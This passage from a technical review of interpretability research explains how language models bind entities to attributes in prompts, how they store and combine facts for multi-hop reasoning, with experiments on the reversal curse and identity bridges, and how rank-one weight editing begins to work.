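Order works well as a tag for two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of 20 and found that order becomes unreliable in the middle of the list. The paper distinguishes three mechanisms for retrieving an answer. Suppose the prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. A positional mechanism identifies Tim as fourth and returns the fourth item. A lexical mechanism returns the item stored with the name "Tim". A reflexive mechanism retrieves a pointer to the word "tea" and follows it.

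All three lead to "tea", so the researchers wrote a second prompt that would separate them. In that prompt Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. They took the hidden state at its last token, from the layer just before the model retrieves an answer, and patched it into the first prompt. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

| What the model uses from the patched state | Answer from the original list |
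|---|---|
| The position, second | Jam |
| The name, Ann | Ale |
| The pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None of these | Tea |

Gemma-2-2B mostly gave the positional answer at both ends of the list, but only about 20 percent of the time in the middle. Many of its other answers there were close neighbours of the positional one, so the positional signal in the middle seems to indicate a region of the list rather than a single item.

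The other two mechanisms compensate for this, and which one the model uses depends on word order. These models process text from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" the token "tea" can receive a copy of "Tim", but not the reverse. The model can therefore use the lexical mechanism to answer what Tim loves but not who loves tea, for which it relies on the reflexive mechanism.

Patching in a pointer to "pie" would have the same effect as patching in the answer "pie" itself. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original list. With this change, the patch no longer made the model answer "cod", although a patch one layer later did. The earlier patch failed as a pointer should, since the word it would point to was missing from the list.

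The team combined the mechanisms into a formula that scores each item i in the list:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex (if i = l) + w_ref (if i = r)

Here p, l and r are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and N is a bell curve around p that is wider in the middle of the list. The weights come from fitting the formula to the model's answers. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by treating every item as equally likely.

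The pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and across ten tasks, though the team ran all ten on only two models. When they spread about 10,000 tokens of filler text through the list, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half, except for the first item. They suggest this could explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long documents. The result also means that an intervention on the order signal, like the one by Dai and colleagues, should be much less reliable for the tenth item of a long list than for the first.

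### Following a chain of variables

Some questions need several bindings in a row. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer with 12 layers to follow them. Each program had 17 lines, most of them irrelevant to the question. The relevant ones might be:

b = 8

q = b

z = q

The model then had to give the value of z, which is 8. Chains could be up to four steps long.

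During the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a number, and it answered correctly about 12 percent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 percent because the model started giving the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99.9 percent for chains of every length.

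Wu and colleagues traced where the trained model holds the value by changing the 8 to another number in a copy of the program and patching hidden states from the copy into the original. The patches worked at tokens on the right-hand side of the equals signs. The value was at the "8" up to about layer 6, then at the "b" in "q = b", and then at the "q" in "z = q". Around layer 10 it was at the "z" in the question, and the last layers moved it to the final token. In the longest chains, which had four steps, the researchers lost track of the value after the second step.

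Values and variable names occupy separate parts of the hidden state. Swapping only the 10 components that best predicted the number gave the intended answer in 92 percent of cases, and swapping the 26 components for the variable name did so in 87 percent. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps. This suggests that the model represents a value similarly at different points in the chain, as role-filler theories predict.

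The fully trained model still used the old shortcut when the answer was on the first line, sending the answer directly to the final token after the first layer. An experimenter who intervened only on the chain would miss this route.

### When objects change boxes

Bindings can also change partway through a text. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then says to swap the contents of R and S, and asks what Box R contains. The model could update the bindings immediately, so that R is bound to the sock from then on, or it could keep the original bindings and apply the swap only when it answers.

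The patching experiments favour the second possibility. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through the tokens for the boxes. If the model had updated its record, the new bindings should have been present at the full stop after the swap instruction. Patching there had only a limited effect, and only for the box named in the question. Patching the last token before the answer had a stronger effect, and it worked for all three boxes. The model seems to replace R's tag with S's at that point and then retrieve the sock from its first mention.

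Gemma-2-9B can bind entities to attributes using a small share of its attention heads. With only 38 of its 672 heads active, it still chose the right object 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for random sets of 38 heads.

Oh and Demberg also tested whether the attention heads that select the source do so by matching tags. Attention compares a query vector, from the token that needs information, with key vectors from earlier tokens. Changing the tag in the query made these heads attend mainly to the other pair in 47 percent of cases, and changing the tags in the keys did so in 31 percent. Changing both nearly cancelled the effect, with the heads attending mainly to the other pair in 12 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for a random change. This test uses the same logic as the double swap of people and countries.

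The result did not carry over well to the other three models. The effects were much weaker in Gemma-3-12B, and changing both did not cancel the effect in the two Llama models. The evidence is therefore better on when models rebind than on how their heads do it.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that probes of Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states found no consistent record of the contents of all the boxes. This agrees with the patching results, though a failed probe is weak evidence by itself, since the model may store the information in a form that the probe can't read.

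Oh and Demberg's prompts are short and artificial, with at most one extra swap as a distraction. If the finding holds more widely, a model that reads a correction in a prompt keeps the earlier statement as well, and has to combine the two again for each question.

### Two characters on one token

In the binding ID account, each token holds one item and one tag. But in a prompt describing Alice and Bob, Bogdan and Lindsey found that Bob's tokens also held Alice's trait, although the model didn't use that copy when asked whether anyone was tall.

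They detected this second record with a new kind of probe. An ordinary probe looks for a trait in one direction of the hidden state, whereas Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe has several classifiers that can each look in a different one. For each character, a separate component called a router decides how much weight each classifier gets at a given token:

predicted trait = softmax(α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₖzₖ)

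Each z is one classifier's list of scores for the 15 possible traits, each α is the weight from the router, and softmax turns the total scores into probabilities. The training data doesn't specify which classifier should handle which character.

With one classifier, the probe identified the traits of all the characters introduced so far with 29.7 percent accuracy. Two classifiers raised this to 47.0 percent and four to 56.3 percent, after which the gains were small. One classifier specialised in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the previous character. The weights of these two correlated at only 0.11, so the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot occupy nearly orthogonal directions. Traits that are similar in one slot are often dissimilar in the other, so the prior-entity slot is not simply a rotated copy of the current-entity slot. Accuracy dropped for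 characters further back, except for the first.

The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and neither slot belonged permanently to one speaker. When the assistant described itself, the model represented the assistant's traits the same way it represented any other character's.

The model seems to use the prior-entity slot to answer "Who came after Alice?" by finding the token whose previous character is Alice. For this question, patching the keys had a larger effect than patching the values, the vectors that attention copies from a token. The model also uses the slot to compare neighbours. In one test, the question was whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits. Bob was cool, and the researchers added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" to his token. The model became more likely to answer yes, but only when they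 added the direction at the input to the MLP blocks. MLP blocks process one token at a time, so they can compare two traits only if both are on the same token.

The prior-entity slot had no effect on answers to direct questions about a character. The researchers asked the model to name the tall character and patched in hidden states from a prompt in which two characters had exchanged traits. Patching those characters' own tokens changed the answer, but patching the tokens of the characters after them didn't, although the exchanged traits were decodable there too. Steering the slot also didn't change the model's output when it recited the whole list.

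A model with this limitation should have trouble when a sentence puts two bindings on one word. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares", where the right answer is "drinks". Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing, and much larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1, often answered incorrectly. Even 75 percent accuracy would not show that a model had solved the task, because a model could reach that score by recording one binding for each object and guessing the other.

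Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the test, succeeded most consistently. Most models were almost perfect when each binding had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name can hold its own binding. So the difficulty seems to come from having to use one token for two bindings.

The study doesn't show how the two successful models do it. They may store each subject and verb as a combined vector, use the two slots more fully, or put one binding on "food" and the other on the full stop. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also avoid the problem by splitting the sentence in two. Limits found in smaller open models may not apply to the strongest ones.

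### What makes these mechanisms arise

Nobody builds binding tags into a language model, so they must come from its architecture, its training data or both. Li and Webb (2026) tried to separate these factors in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch. Each problem gave one example of an ABA or ABB pattern in arbitrary tokens, followed by the start of a second example. The correct completion of "sun hat" is "sun" after "cat dog cat" and "hat" after "cat dog dog".

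The transformers Li and Webb trained developed symbol abstraction heads, which researchers had already found in large language models. These attention heads compare the third token with the two before it and record which of them it repeats. The record is nearly the same whatever the tokens are. To measure how much a network relied on this record, Li and Webb calculated the average hidden state at the third token for each pattern and replaced one average with the other. The flip rate is the share of problems where the network then gave the answer required by the opposite pattern.

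| What they varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns (100 tokens) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that only ever fill one role | 100%: near 0% | 0%: 98% |

The first row is the least informative, since networks with few training examples did not learn to solve new problems. In the last row, every network solved new problems of the kind it had trained on. This row resembles the "hedgehog" experiment, in which networks made mistakes with a word they had seen only as a subject. If each token appears in only one role, a network can learn which tokens belong where without a general representation of the role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, such networks failed with a vocabulary of 100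 but succeeded with larger vocabularies.

Each network was measured when it first reached 95 percent accuracy. With small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply later if training continued long enough, so in those cases low diversity delayed the mechanism but did not prevent it.

Architecture made much less difference. The flip rate was still 100 percent when each position had its own MLP weights, and when queries, keys and values came from the same matrix. It was about 90 percent when a small network replaced the usual comparison of queries and keys. Even a network made only of MLP layers reached 100 percent, although it took about twice as many training steps to learn the task.

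Li and Webb found a similar pattern when they exchanged binding IDs in a task with two entity-attribute pairs. The flip rate was 100 percent for both a transformer and an MLP network. It fell to 44 percent when each token in the training data appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute, and to 23 percent when the vocabulary had only five tokens.

These networks were small and their tasks were simple. The pattern-completion networks also lacked two other types of attention head that large language models use to apply a rule after inferring it. The results are good evidence that binding mechanisms do not require a transformer, but weaker evidence about what produces them in a model trained on ordinary text.

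### From prompts to weights

Suppose a prompt says that Liv Aronsen is a citizen of Japan and her brother Nils is a citizen of Norway. The model will probably tag Liv and Japan as one pair and Nils and Norway as another, and an experimenter could swap their citizenships by swapping the tags. The tags are shared slots in a limited sense. They are reusable, since similar ones work for people and for coloured shapes, but they do not gather everything about Liv in one place. Her citizenship is stored on the token "Japan", and the model may use a copy on a later token to answer some questions but not others. If the prompt later corrects her citizenship, the original record may stay unchanged.

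None of this shows how a model stores what it learned about her in training. Feng and Steinhardt point out that those facts come from the weights, while bindings from a prompt must be in the activations.

Models might well store facts in their weights differently from how they bind entities to attributes within a prompt. In Li and Webb's binding task, the pairs of entities and attributes changed with every sequence, so memorising them didn't help. Facts about the world are much more stable. For example, Liv is Norwegian in every text that mentions her citizenship, so a model can predict those texts by learning one association.

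## Whether stored facts share one representation of an entity

Even if a model stores each fact about Liv Aronsen as one association, all those associations could start from a single hidden state that stands for her, which would be a shared slot in sense (c). Or her name and the phrase "the founder of the Havn Quartet" could lead to different hidden states, each with its own associations. Studies of unedited models and of small models trained from scratch suggest that models can use a shared representation of an entity partway through a computation, but that the facts attached to it are more available in some layers than in others.

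### How a model recalls a single fact

Most research on recall builds on an account that Mor Geva and colleagues published in 2023. On this account, given the prompt "Liv Aronsen is a citizen of", a model's early layers would combine the tokens of the name at its last token, and their MLP blocks would add information the model associates with her, such as Norway, Bergen and the violin. The relation, citizenship, would reach the last token of the prompt. Attention heads in later layers would then read from the name's last token and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

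If a question begins with Liv Aronsen's name, the model can read from this enriched hidden state. But if the question describes her without naming her, or has her name as the answer, the model has to identify her during the computation, in a later layer. Her facts are fully shared only if the model produces the same representation there and later layers can use it in the same way.

### Entities the prompt doesn't name

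Two-hop questions are a good test because the bridge entity never appears in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". To trace how, they built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features, many of them easy to interpret, replace the MLP neurons. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin.

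To test this in the real model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features identified from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The part of the model that looks up capitals can evidently use a representation of a state taken from a different prompt. Some replacements, all of them places that aren't US states, had to be activated more strongly.

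Both prompts had the same wording apart from the city, so the swap shows that the lookup works the same way whichever city led to the state. It doesn't show that the model would use the same representation to answer a question about the governor of Texas. The model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. These are also selected successes, since the method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

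Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the same sequence more systematically in six openly available models. Their queries had the form "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They discarded queries that a model could still answer without the song title or without the word "performer", since those don't require the intermediate step. To see which entity a hidden state represented, they copied the state into a separate prompt that makes the model describe it.

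The bridge entity, John Lennon in this example, appeared at the last token of the song title in 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model, mostly in the early layers. The answer, Yoko Ono, appeared later, at the last token of the prompt. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, when the model answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average and the answer around layer 17.

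This order can fail because the model may identify Lennon only after passing the layers that could have supplied his spouse. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. On queries that a model got wrong despite recalling each fact correctly on its own, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same token and let the computation continue from there. For 32 to 66 percent of these failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

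That range is an upper limit for any fixed pair of layers, because it counts a failure as repaired if any pair worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Still, the result bears on whether facts share a representation, because the early layers could often use one that the model had formed much later. The failures therefore came from the later layers' inability to look up the next fact from that representation, not from the representation itself.

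### Why learning "A is B" doesn't teach "B is A"

After learning "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", a language model usually can't name Mary Stone's husband. This failure, called the reversal curse, concerns facts stored in the weights. When the facts are in the prompt, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists, a model can answer in both directions.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the model has two representations of Mary Stone and fails to connect them. One forms in the lower layers when a question contains her name, and the other forms in the upper layers, as a prediction, when she is the answer. Ordinary training doesn't require the two to match, so the model can't use what it learns about her as an answer when she is the subject.

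To test whether transformers can learn reversal at all, Wang and Sun first replaced names with a separate learned vector for each entity and relation. They used six pairs of inverse relations. For one group of entities, they trained the model on facts in both directions, so it could learn that "wife of" reverses "husband of". For a second group, they trained it on only one direction of each fact and tested it on the other.

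The metric was mean reciprocal rank, which scores 1 if the right answer comes first in the model's ranking, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, then averages the scores. Transformers with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98. These are each model's best scores at any point in training, so they are a little high, but with thousands of candidate entities they are far above chance.

Wang and Sun then gave every entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained ordinary models to predict the names. Accuracy on reversed facts was zero regardless of network depth. The architecture can therefore reverse facts, but training on names doesn't produce that ability.

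This matters for the test in which Liv Aronsen is described as "the founder of the Havn Quartet". If the training text only said "Liv Aronsen founded the Havn Quartet", the model may be unable to identify her from the quartet's name. It would then fail to report her new citizenship for a reason unrelated to the edit.

### How similar names mix updates

Names cause a second difficulty, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. A model can't change its representation of a person directly, because that representation is an activation. It can only change the weights that produce it, and other people's representations depend on the same weights. Take the last MLP layer before the representation is complete. If a and b are the representations of two people, then, ignoring some details,

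a = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

b = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₙvₙ

Each v is the vector that one neuron writes, and α and β are how strongly each name activates the neurons. Let gₐ and g_b be the directions in which training is trying to move a and b. A training step with learning rate η adjusts every v, and the two representations move by

Δa = η‖α‖² gₐ + η(α · β) g_b

Δb = η‖β‖² g_b + η(α · β) gₐ

The first term in each line is the intended change. The second is the other person's change, and its size depends on how much the two names activate the same neurons.

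Suppose the model also represents a cellist called Liv Aronsson. Let the activations of three neurons be α = (1, 1, 0) for the violinist's name and β = (0, 1, 1) for the cellist's, so ‖α‖² = 2 and α · β = 1. If a training text is only about the violinist, g_b is zero, so the violinist's representation moves by 2ηgₐ and the cellist's still moves half as much, by ηgₐ. If the two names activated entirely different neurons, α · β would be zero and the cellist's representation would not change.

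The derivation treats the activation strengths as fixed, although training changes them too, and it covers only one layer. Wang and Sun expect the distortion to build up over several layers, and their experiments support this. They built a model that predicts entity representations instead of names, which forces an entity to have the same representation as subject and as answer. This model learned reversal, but its performance fell as they added layers and as more entities shared a first name or surname. In the deeper versions, performance fell almost to zero when 20 entities shared each name token.

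Making the network wider helped only a little. Replacing the last MLP layer of the part that recognises names with a memory layer, which in effect gives each name its own vector, helped much more. Extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement, because a wider network with nearly the same number of effective parameters did much worse. But reversal still failed when Wang and Sun added the memory layer to an ordinary transformer, so keeping entities separate helped only once each entity had a consistent representation.

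A model with both modifications could also derive new values from facts as it learned them, which is close to the propagation an editor wants. Wang and Sun trained it on statements like "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z". The model has to reverse the last statement to give Z its value, which it can then use to work out other variables. It solved problems with up to about 6,500 facts, in which the unknown was three steps from the known values, and did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same facts in their prompts. Ordinary transformers trained on the facts failed.

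The design depends on knowing in advance where the network holds its representations, and on every name standing for exactly one thing. Wang and Sun warn that the memory layer would interfere if two names referred to the same thing. "Liv Aronsen" and "Livaro" would get separate vectors, and the model would again represent them as two unconnected people.

### When later layers lack the second fact

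Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated two conditions for answering a two-hop question: having a consistent representation of the bridge entity, and having layers that can look something up from it. They trained an 8-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The model saw every fact by itself. It also saw many two-hop questions, but the researchers kept 5 percent of the facts out of these. They then tested it on new two-hop questions of four kinds:

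| First fact | Second fact | Result after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Used in other two-hop questions | Used in other two-hop questions | Succeeds |
| Only seen by itself | Used in other two-hop questions | Succeeds, but later in training |
| Used in other two-hop questions | Only seen by itself | Fails |
| Only seen by itself | Only seen by itself | Fails |

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to find out what the successes depended on. In the running example, suppose the model is working out the currency of Liv Aronsen's country of citizenship and forms a representation of Norway in its middle layers. The researchers would replace that hidden state with the representation of Norway the model forms when asked which country Bergen is in, and check whether the model still answers "krone".

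Early in training, such replacements usually failed, so the model's representation of Norway depended on how the model had reached it. The replacements worked more often as training went on. For replacements drawn from facts that had appeared in two-hop questions, the improvement coincided with the success in the first row of the table. For facts the model had only seen by themselves, it came later and coincided with the success in the second row. So the model gradually developed something like a shared representation of each bridge entity as it became able to answer new two-hop questions.

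The failures in the last two rows show that this isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues trace them to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model answers "Norway's currency is", the lower layers find the krone, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced this conversion almost perfectly for single facts, but did clearly worse for two-hop questions. In those questions, the upper layers receive Norway instead of the krone and have to look up the currency. They learn to look up a fact only if training has used it as the second step of a question.

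If that diagnosis is right, the failure should go away when the upper layers can do what the lower layers do. Giving the upper layers extra training on the missing facts, with hidden states as inputs instead of tokens, substantially improved the results. A simpler remedy was a looped architecture, in which the hidden states go through the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, which is a permanent version of back-patching. On the second pass, the model can then look up Norway's currency with the same weights it uses when that question is asked alone.

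Looping also changes the representation. The weights that process the word "Norway" on the first pass must process the inferred Norway on the second, so training pushes the two to look alike. In the standard model, the cosine similarity between the bridge entity's hidden state at layer 5 and the state of the same entity as an input at layer 1 was about zero. In the looped model it was 0.81. These are the looped models' accuracies on the kinds of question that include a fact only seen by itself:

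| Model and data | Only the first fact | Only the second fact | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, artificial facts | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, artificial facts | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, facts from Wikidata | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, facts from Wikidata | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The standard model stayed near chance on the second and third kinds. The improvement is large, but the Llama-style results show that a model with shared weights may still fail to combine two facts if it has never combined either one with anything else.

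### Separate copies of each fact

If only the layers that hold a fact can use it, a transformer without loops may need to store the same fact more than once. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) looked for such copies by measuring how much of a model's capacity the facts take up. Earlier work had found that a transformer can memorise about 2 bits of factual information per parameter, so the size a model needs to learn a set of questions should indicate how it stores the answers.

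For N people with R relations each, where every relation points to another person, there are three possibilities:

| How the model could answer | Bits needed | With 1,000 people and 17 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Store each fact once and use it for both steps | N × R × log₂N | 0.17 million |
| Store each fact twice, in earlier and later layers | 2 × N × R × log₂N | 0.34 million |
| Memorise every two-hop answer | N × R² × log₂N | 2.9 million |

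Models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters fitted the second possibility far better than the other two. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, they came close to the first possibility. Writing "Bob's mother is Mary" puts "Mary" back in the input, so the same early layers can process the name again.

The models' mistakes supported the same conclusion. Johnston and colleagues trained the models on certain facts individually but kept those facts out of one position in the two-hop questions. No model could then use the facts in that position without written reasoning. Probes did not support the conclusion, because the intermediate person was no easier to detect in models that seemed to combine two facts than in models that had memorised the answers. The capacity estimate is also approximate, since the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts instead of the expected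 2.

Zhang and colleagues' second row doesn't fit a strict version of this account. Their model could use a fact as the first step even if it had only seen the fact by itself, whereas Johnston and colleagues' models could not. This is possibly because Johnston and colleagues' models were close to the limit of what they could store, while Zhang and colleagues' model had plenty of room for its 40,000 facts and trained for long after it had memorised them. In both studies, the second step is a problem. Learning a fact by itself doesn't make it available to the layers that would need it for that step.

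A second copy would seriously complicate editing. Changing the copy that the model uses to answer "Liv Aronsen's citizenship?" might not change the copy it uses when her name is an intermediate result, as in the question about the quartet's founder.

### Identity bridges

Another remedy changes the training data instead of the network. An identity bridge is a training example whose input and target output are the same entity, such as "Norway" followed by "Norway". Artificial datasets for two-hop questions usually omit these examples. Without them, nothing trains the model to treat Norway as the same entity when it is the answer in one set of examples and the subject in another.

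Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on single facts but no two-hop questions. Without identity bridges, patching the model's inferred bridge entity in place of the real one never produced the right second answer. With identity bridges, GPT-2 and three newer designs answered two-hop questions almost perfectly in the simplest setting, where each subject had one first relation. Their accuracy fell steadily as that number rose to nine.

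To explain this, Lin and colleagues analysed a much simpler model, whose accuracy fell in a similar way. It has one layer and gives every token equal attention, so each input token contributes a fixed score to every possible output and the model adds up the scores:

score(answer) = score from subject + score from first relation + score from second relation

This model can't work in steps, because the sum never computes the bridge entity. It can answer "krone" only if the name "Liv Aronsen" itself adds a high score for "krone", although no training example connects the two.

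Lin and colleagues show that gradient descent can create that connection. Among all the score tables that fit the training data, it favours one with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is smaller when the rows of a table share a pattern. A two-by-two table, simpler than the ones in their proofs, illustrates the effect. Let p be the score that Liv contributes to "krone", and q the score that Norway contributes to "Norway":

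| Input | Score for "Norway" | Score for "krone" |
|---|---|---|
| Liv Aronsen | 1 | p |
| Norway | q | 1 |

The nuclear norm of this table is the square root of 2 + p² + q² + 2|1 − pq|. An identity bridge sets q to 1. The norm is then about 2.24 if p is 0 and exactly 2 if p is 1, so training favours the link between Liv and "krone". Without the bridge, q is free and the norm is 2 whether p and q are both 0 or both 1, so nothing favours the link.

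Lin and colleagues prove the general version for their simple model. The right answer to a two-hop question always gets the highest score if there are identity bridges, and never does otherwise. The proofs assume equal attention to all tokens, one relation for each step, many entities, and training that has converged to the solution gradient descent favours.

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove a similar pair of theorems for a model that can learn where to attend, made up of one attention block followed by a linear layer. The theorems assume that all entities and relations start out as vectors at right angles, that the attention block finishes training before the linear layer begins, and that the vectors are long while the initial weights and learning rate are small. With identity bridges, and enough repetition of the bridges and the first facts, the model reaches a point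 where it makes no two-hop errors. Without identity bridges, it never does better than guessing during training.

In a GPT-2 trained in the standard way, the success rate was 99.7 percent with identity bridges and zero without them. The mechanism in the theorems is a strong form of sharing, in which the representations of the subject and the bridge entity become nearly parallel, so whatever the model learns about Norway also applies to Liv Aronsen. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between the two representations was 0.96 with the bridges and 0.02 without them.

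That is also a weakness, because Liv Aronsen and Norway are different entities. Xu and colleagues' test prompts contain only the subject and the second relation, so they amount to asking for "Liv Aronsen's currency". This works if each subject has a single first relation. But a real person has a citizenship, a birthplace and an employer, and her representation can't be parallel to all three at once. This probably helps explain why accuracy fell in Lin and colleagues' experiments as they added relations.

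Alignment can also transfer properties between things that merely resemble each other. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues taught models, for example, that chairs and sofas are both for resting and that a sofa is furniture, then tested whether the models would call a chair furniture. Qwen-3-8B made the inference 75 percent of the time when it first learned what the two had in common, and 34 percent of the time when it learned part of this last. A model that already treats Livaro and Liv Aronsen as alike is therefore more likely to apply a new fact to both names than one that learns of the connection afterwards. For the same reason, it could also apply the fact to another violinist from Bergen.

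### Shortcuts in large models

Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining already gives large language models something like identity bridges, because it includes many texts that repeat a name. They also argue that large models use direct links from subject to answer. They fine-tuned such models on single facts and then gave them prompts with the first relation missing, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". Even with these prompts, the probability of the author's birthplace rose for questions the models had learned to answer, but it rose only slightly for questions they still got wrong.

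Either a direct link or a two-step process could explain this. In the two-step process, the model might infer that only the author could have been born somewhere, find the author, and continue from there. Lin and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that challenges the claim that a bridge entity always comes first. In that study, the answer could be read from a model's hidden states before the bridge entity could.

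The swap from Texas to California is harder to explain with shortcuts alone. If "Dallas" led to "Austin" only through a direct link, replacing Texas would not have changed the answer. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut in the same prompt, so the two accounts are compatible. A model may use an intermediate entity and a direct link together, and their relative strength may vary between questions. An edit that changed only the intermediate entity would then compete with the direct link, which would still promote the old answer.

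### How well current models combine facts

Shortcuts are least likely when a question combines facts that no ordinary text would put together. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions of this kind, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning:

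| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Gemini's written reasoning can't be turned off. Greenblatt marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, but Gemini may sometimes have reasoned without this showing up in the data.

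The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 are from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300 as irrelevant filler. Without the filler, Gemini scored 46 percent on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17 percent. Filler gives the model more tokens to compute with but no more layers, and it doesn't let a result return to an earlier layer. So finding the bridge entity too late is probably not the only reason models fail.

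*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that Astra is much better at multi-hop questions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a selection of problems that Sol did badly on, Astra was good at some and still bad at others.

Smaller models do much worse. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, that could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-hop question about birth years, even though the facts were in the prompt. By contrast, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could follow two or three steps through tables in its prompt without error if the prompt repeated the problem and the tables. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and found that the number of layers they needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, while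 the training data they needed grew exponentially.

The improvement on familiar facts may not extend to facts a model has just learned. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models that learned two invented facts from separate documents could not combine them without writing out their reasoning. Training that forced the two facts into the right order of layers didn't help, which is more evidence that depth isn't the whole explanation. The models succeeded when both facts were in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also combine a newly learned fact with one from pretraining.

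Identity bridges could plausibly explain that last result. Japan appears many times in pretraining, both as an answer and as a subject, but a newly invented entity appears only in the few ways its fine-tuning documents present it. The change to Liv Aronsen's citizenship is then a relatively easy case, since only the link from her to Japan is new and the model already learned in pretraining that Japan uses the yen. A model would have more trouble inferring where she performs if it were taught separately that she now plays in an invented orchestra and which city that orchestra is based in.

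## How weight edits write a fact and why they disturb others

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) can create the new link from Liv Aronsen to Japan by using a formula to calculate a change to a single weight matrix, then adding that change to the matrix. Later editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, build on the same formula. The formula can also be used to calculate how much an edit to Liv changes the matrix's output for everyone else.

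### An MLP layer as a memory

An MLP block has two weight matrices. The first turns the hidden state into a list of neuron activations, and the second, W, turns those activations into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat W as a memory for pairs of vectors, in which an input k (the key) retrieves an output v (the value):

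v = Wk

At the last token of a person's name, the key identifies the person and the value holds what this layer adds about them. The key here is the whole list of neuron activations, unlike in the neuron-by-neuron reading of MLP blocks. Two people therefore have similar keys if their names activate many of the same neurons.

A single weight matrix W has to store many key-value pairs. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of a matrix V, the best W minimizes the sum of squared errors between WK and V. With more pairs than neurons, the fit is generally approximate.

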